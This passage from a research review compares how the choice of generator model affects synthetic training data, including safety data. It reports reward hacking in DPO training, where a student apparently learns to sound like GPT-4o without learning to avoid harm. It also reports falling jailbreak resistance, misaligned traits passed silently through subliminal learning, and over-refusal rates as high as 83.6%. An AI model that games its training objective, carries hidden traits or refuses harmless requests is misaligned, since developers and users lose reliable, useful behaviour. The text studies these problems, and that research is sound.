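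Style may not be the whole explanation, since TESSY's training data may have been better as well as more familiar. With a limit of 40,000 tokens per response, TESSY's mixed method solved 11 percentage points more OJBench problems than GPT-OSS-120B did alone, because GPT-OSS-120B often needed more tokens to finish. Familiarity also wasn't enough by itself. Qwen3-8B's OJBench score fell to 14.2% when it trained on data it had written entirely itself with the help of GPT-OSS-120B's reference answers.

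Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, adapted the questions to the student rather than the responses. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student generates an answer and a teacher model corrects it token by token, using the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible continuations. They trained a question-writing model to find questions where the teacher favors different tokens from the student, but ones the student already rates as fairly likely.

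In coding, with Qwen3-4B as the student, these questions raised its average score from 28.7% to 39.6%, compared with 33.5% for questions from an untrained copy of the student. The teacher scored 41.8%. A stronger teacher, which scored 50.0%, raised the same student to only 35.7%. Having the teacher write the questions also worked less well than training the question writer. These results are averages over three training runs. They don't directly show which model would write the best data for supervised fine-tuning, because the teacher corrects the student's own text.

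### Questions of the right difficulty

A generator may write good questions at the wrong level of difficulty, as Claude may have done with its very hard programming problems. Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Autodata*, adjusted the difficulty directly. Their system writes a question from a source document and gives it to the future student, which is a weak model, and to a much stronger model. If the results are unsuitable, the system tries again with feedback on what went wrong.

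In computer science, ordinary prompting produced questions that were too easy. The weak model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.68 out of 1, and a model about a hundred times larger scored 0.70. After revision, the scores were 0.46 and 0.77. Legal questions were too hard. The weak model averaged 0.16, and many questions got zero on nearly every attempt. Revision raised its average to 0.28.

Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model on equal numbers of ordinary and revised questions.

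| Test | Before training | Ordinary questions | Revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, ordinary questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, revised questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |

The legal result is the most convincing, because PRBench-Legal is an outside benchmark and GPT-5 did not help write the data. The small model outscored the untrained 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.404. The benefit was much smaller in a third domain, scientific reasoning, where revised questions raised the score on an outside benchmark by 1.0 point and ordinary questions raised it by 0.7.

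Difficulty is especially important for these students because they learned by reinforcement learning. The student attempts each question several times, and training favours its better attempts. If every attempt scores zero, there is no better attempt to favour. AgoraBench uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the student copies a finished response and can learn something even from a question it could never have answered. The results make it more plausible, but don't establish, that Claude's problems were too hard for Llama-3.1-8B.

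### Where strong generators and checking help

A weak generator doesn't help with problems it can't solve. In mathematics experiments, PerSyn sent a small share of prompts to models that produce long reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues reassigned these prompts to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a capable model that reasons more briefly, it answered only 7.4% of them correctly, and the student's average performance fell by 1.3%. But students trained entirely on long reasoning often repeated themselves without reaching an answer, so they did worse than students trained on PerSyn's mixture.

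*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) combines the strengths of different generators. The task is to write proofs that Rust programs are correct, which a tool called Verus checks automatically. A fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters produced 6.9 million verified programs, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed 4,557 step-by-step records of its work on proofs. About 30% of these records came from harder tasks in real systems, and the rest from a sample of the synthetic programs. According to the paper, such records do little for a model that lacks basic skill with Verus, so the student needed the simpler data too. With 100 attempts allowed per task, the finished student proved 83% of a set of small programs, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On tasks from real systems, the student proved 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 54%.

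Checking can also help a student outperform its generator. In *ChartVerse*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. They calculated the correct answers from the code that draws each chart, and kept only questions that the 30-billion-parameter generator sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Their 8-billion-parameter student averaged 64.1% on six chart benchmarks, compared with 62.9% for the generator. They didn't test a weaker or stronger generator, so the student's success may owe more to the checking than to the choice of generator.

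### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the student has already learned. Training on GPT-OSS-120B's data made Qwen3-8B worse, but Huang and colleagues found that the same data improved the base version of that model. Learning to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning may cause a post-trained model to lose a good one, a smaller risk for a base model because it has few habits to lose. AgoraBench always starts from a base model, so its results may not apply to improving a post-trained model.

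Filtering also affects how useful the data is. AgoraBench keeps every wrong solution, while the Rust and chart projects discard data that fails a check, so a generator's mistakes do less harm in those projects.

The best generator depends heavily on the student and the task, so a small trial is often the safest way to choose one. A trial normally needs a trustworthy test set, but RoSE, a selection method from 2025, uses the candidates' own data instead. It trains a small model on each generator's data, tests it on data from all the other generators, and picks the generator whose student has the highest average score. Unlike a judge's score, this measures what a student learns. But if all the candidates make the same mistake, students that learn it will score higher.

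## What the findings imply for alignment data written by models

Developers also use model-written data to shape behaviour, such as which requests a model refuses and whether it expresses uncertainty. A model can write example responses or rank existing ones, and the resulting data can train the same model or a different one. Bootstrapping alignment data means using models instead of people for this work.

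Anthropic made the approach well known in 2022 with Constitutional AI. Its researchers gave a model a list of principles, had it criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness.

Kim and colleagues write that synthetic data "holds significant potential in aligning LMs towards human preferences", but their study focuses on mathematics, coding and instruction following, and they leave biases, safety and the robustness of aligned behaviour to future work. Anything AgoraBench implies for alignment is therefore an inference. If a model's skill at solving problems doesn't reliably predict how useful the training data it writes will be, its own good behaviour may not reliably predict how useful its alignment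 data will be either.

### Instruction following is not safety

AgoraBench's instruction-following scores are less relevant to alignment than they seem. A student model can improve on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard by writing clearer and fuller answers to ordinary requests. Neither test measures whether the model would help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

Training can raise a model's score on a chat benchmark while making the model less safe. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) gave further training to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open chat model, and its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Its average resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The rate at which it refused plainly harmful requests hardly changed, so a test using only such requests would have missed the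 loss.

### Preference pairs from weak models

In that experiment, two small models wrote the training data: Qwen2.5-3B wrote the preferred response to each prompt, and the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the rejected one. Nobody checked which response was better. Geng and colleagues then trained a student on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The student's average on 11 general benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 preference data, written largely by much stronger models and ranked by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

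In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning on weak models' responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs containing the same responses raised it to 64.5. AgoraBench uses only supervised fine-tuning, so a model that does badly in it might still be useful for writing preference pairs.

The delta learning hypothesis is that a student can learn from the difference in quality within a pair even if both responses are poor. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. There, the average update moves the student in the direction

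$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the teachers that supply the preferred and rejected answers. Errors that the teachers share cancel out. If the first teacher is more accurate, the remainder points at least partly towards the right answer.

But the subtraction also preserves any other consistent difference between the two teachers, including an unwanted one. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is why jailbreak resistance fell, since Qwen2.5-3B was easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B. That can't be the whole explanation, because training the student to prefer Llama-3.2-3B's responses to Llama-3.2-1B's also lowered its resistance, to 82.0%, even though the larger Llama was harder to jailbreak. The official Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared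 by all these datasets bring out few useful differences in safety.

### The student's own responses compared with GPT-4o's

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of safety data directly in *More is Less*. They used DPO to train each of six models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters and from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on several sets of pairs based on the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. They then gave each student 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench test. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The averages below are calculated from the individual students' results.

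| Preferred response | Rejected response | Average attack success | Range across students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own, picked by a reward model | Student's own, picked by a reward model | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| Picked by a reward model from 11 models | Picked by a reward model from the same 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset, labelled by people | Original dataset, labelled by people | 25.7% | 4–41% |
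| Picked by a reward model from six small models | Picked by a reward model from the same six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o's | Student's own | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Student's own | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Original dataset's preferred response | Student's own | 56.5% | 31–69% |

All six students were safest after training on pairs of their own responses. Attack success was about 40 points higher with the GPT-4o pairs, but most of that gap seems to come from how the preferred response was chosen, not from which model wrote it. GPT-4o's answer was always preferred, even if the student's was safer, whereas a reward model chose between the student's own responses. When the reward model chose from the responses of all 11 models, including GPT-4o, attack success was only 8 points higher than with the student's own responses.

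Even the remaining 8 points depend on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder score, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase. By that score, the 11-model pool did better than the student's own responses, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because an answer can be harmless without a stock refusal. Still, the advantage of self-generated data over a well-filtered mixture is uncertain.

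Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the GPT-4o pairs to reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the training objective without learning what its designers intended. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, and the training loss fell close to zero within a few steps. The student may have learned to sound like GPT-4o rather than to avoid harm. This explanation is plausible, but they could not identify the shortcut the student used. They tried matching average lengths, removing formatting marks and matching relevance to the prompt in pairs that contrasted the original dataset's preferred responses with the student's own. Attack success was 51% before these changes and 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively, after them.

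The source of the training pairs made little difference to the average score on five general benchmarks. The clearest exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPT-4o pairs beat self-generated pairs there for all six models, by about 6 points on average, so the best source for safety may not be the best for truthfulness. The benchmark scores came from separate students trained on general prompts, so they don't show that the unsafe students kept their abilities. The safety test also didn't measure over-refusal, so a student that refused every request would have received a perfect score.

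### Newer comparisons of safety data

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) is the closest parallel to AgoraBench in safety. Pathmanathan and Huang had seven teacher models reason about written safety rules before answering, then fine-tuned six student models on the reasoning and answers without the rules. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but students of larger or safer teachers were not consistently safer. Weak teachers did damage their students' general ability. Qwen2.5-14B lost roughly half its score on general tests after training on data from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

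*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) found a similar result in a small comparison. It used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to prepare safety data for a model that reads images, and GPT-4o-mini's data reduced successful attacks the most. However, each dataset had only about 360 question-and-answer pairs, and the comparison used only one safety test. GPT-4o-mini's short answers also made the trained model's answers shorter, which may have helped.

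In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own safety data. They told the student that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, then used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to discard unsafe responses. They trained the student on the remaining responses without the hint, along with its normal answers to harmless requests. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced harmful responses on the HarmBench test from 38.2% to 9.6%. Training on STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger model, reduced them only to 33.7%.

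Self-generated data did not always produce the safest student. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B gave fewer harmful responses after training on STAR-1 than after training on its own data, but it also refused more harmless requests (12% versus 1.6%). Lee and colleagues then had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B write data for each other. The DeepSeek model's safety average, which combines harmful responses and over-refusal, improved by 14.3 points with Qwen3's data and 8.0 with its own. But both students became worse at reasoning, and Qwen3 lost 22.6 points.

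Over-refusal needs its own score. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on fixed, immediate refusals, it gave harmful answers to 11.8% of the prompts in one test, compared with 33.9% when trained on self-generated data. But it also refused 83.6% of harmless requests.

Both *ThinkSafe* and Pathmanathan and Huang's study used Llama Guard 3 to filter the training data and again to judge the student models. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect that classifier's criteria for harm.

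### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also acquire traits that nobody thought to test. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a generator's preferences can pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies in which misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through subliminal learning.

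Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models, which suggested the teacher and student had to share a base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base isn't necessary, though it helped a lot in their number experiments. With small Pythia models, 97% of training runs with a shared base produced a stronger preference than any control run. In those runs, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their original training data in different orders, only 19% of runs beat every control, typically by 0.8 points. But a shared base gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of its text.

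It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. The effect also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer without LoRA, but mostly studied small models and harmless preferences.

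Subliminal learning complicates choosing a generator that fits the student. Close relatives of the student often fit well, but they also passed on their traits most in the number experiments. An unchanged copy of the student should pose little risk of this kind, because it has no traits that the student lacks. A relative that was trained differently or prompted with a persona poses more risk. Removing suspicious examples may not help, since the filtered number lists passed on traits without containing anything suspicious. An unrelated generator probably lowers the risk but may weaken the student's reasoning, as in the exchange between Qwen3 and DeepSeek. It doesn't remove the risk, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text.

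### A design for testing alignment data

The following benchmark design is a proposal based on this evidence. Like AgoraBench, it would vary only the generator. The seed prompts would include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and questions likely to elicit confident but unsupported answers. One student would be a base model and another would already have had safety training, since *ThinkSafe* depends on what the student has already learned about safety.

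The generators would include the student itself, some related models and several unrelated ones. The test would need about 14 generators, compared with AgoraBench's six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7 between a generator's own safety and its student's. If the test included preference pairs, the same reward model would choose the preferred response in every condition, to avoid the main confound in *More is Less*.

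Harmful compliance, over-refusal and honesty would each have a separate score, because a student can improve on one by getting worse on another. Raw rates would be clearer than PGR, which would be a poor choice because a base model that rarely refuses may do better on over-refusal than the reference model. The judge would be a different model from any that filtered the data. Each test would have about 1,000 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points for a true rate of 30%, compared with 9 points for the 100 prompts in *More is Less*.

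To check for inherited traits, the researchers could give a copy of each generator a harmless trait, such as a favourite animal, and remove every mention of it from the data the copy produces. They would then compare students trained on that data with students trained on data from the original generator. This would show how easily traits pass from a particular generator to a particular student, but it wouldn't reveal an unknown bad trait. To look for one, they could also ask the students a wide range of questions unrelated to the training data.

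Each repeat would need newly generated data as well as a new training run, because Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected subliminal learning much more than the training seed did. With 14 generators, two students and three repeats, the main comparison would take 84 training runs, fewer than AgoraBench's 99. The marker tests would need further runs.
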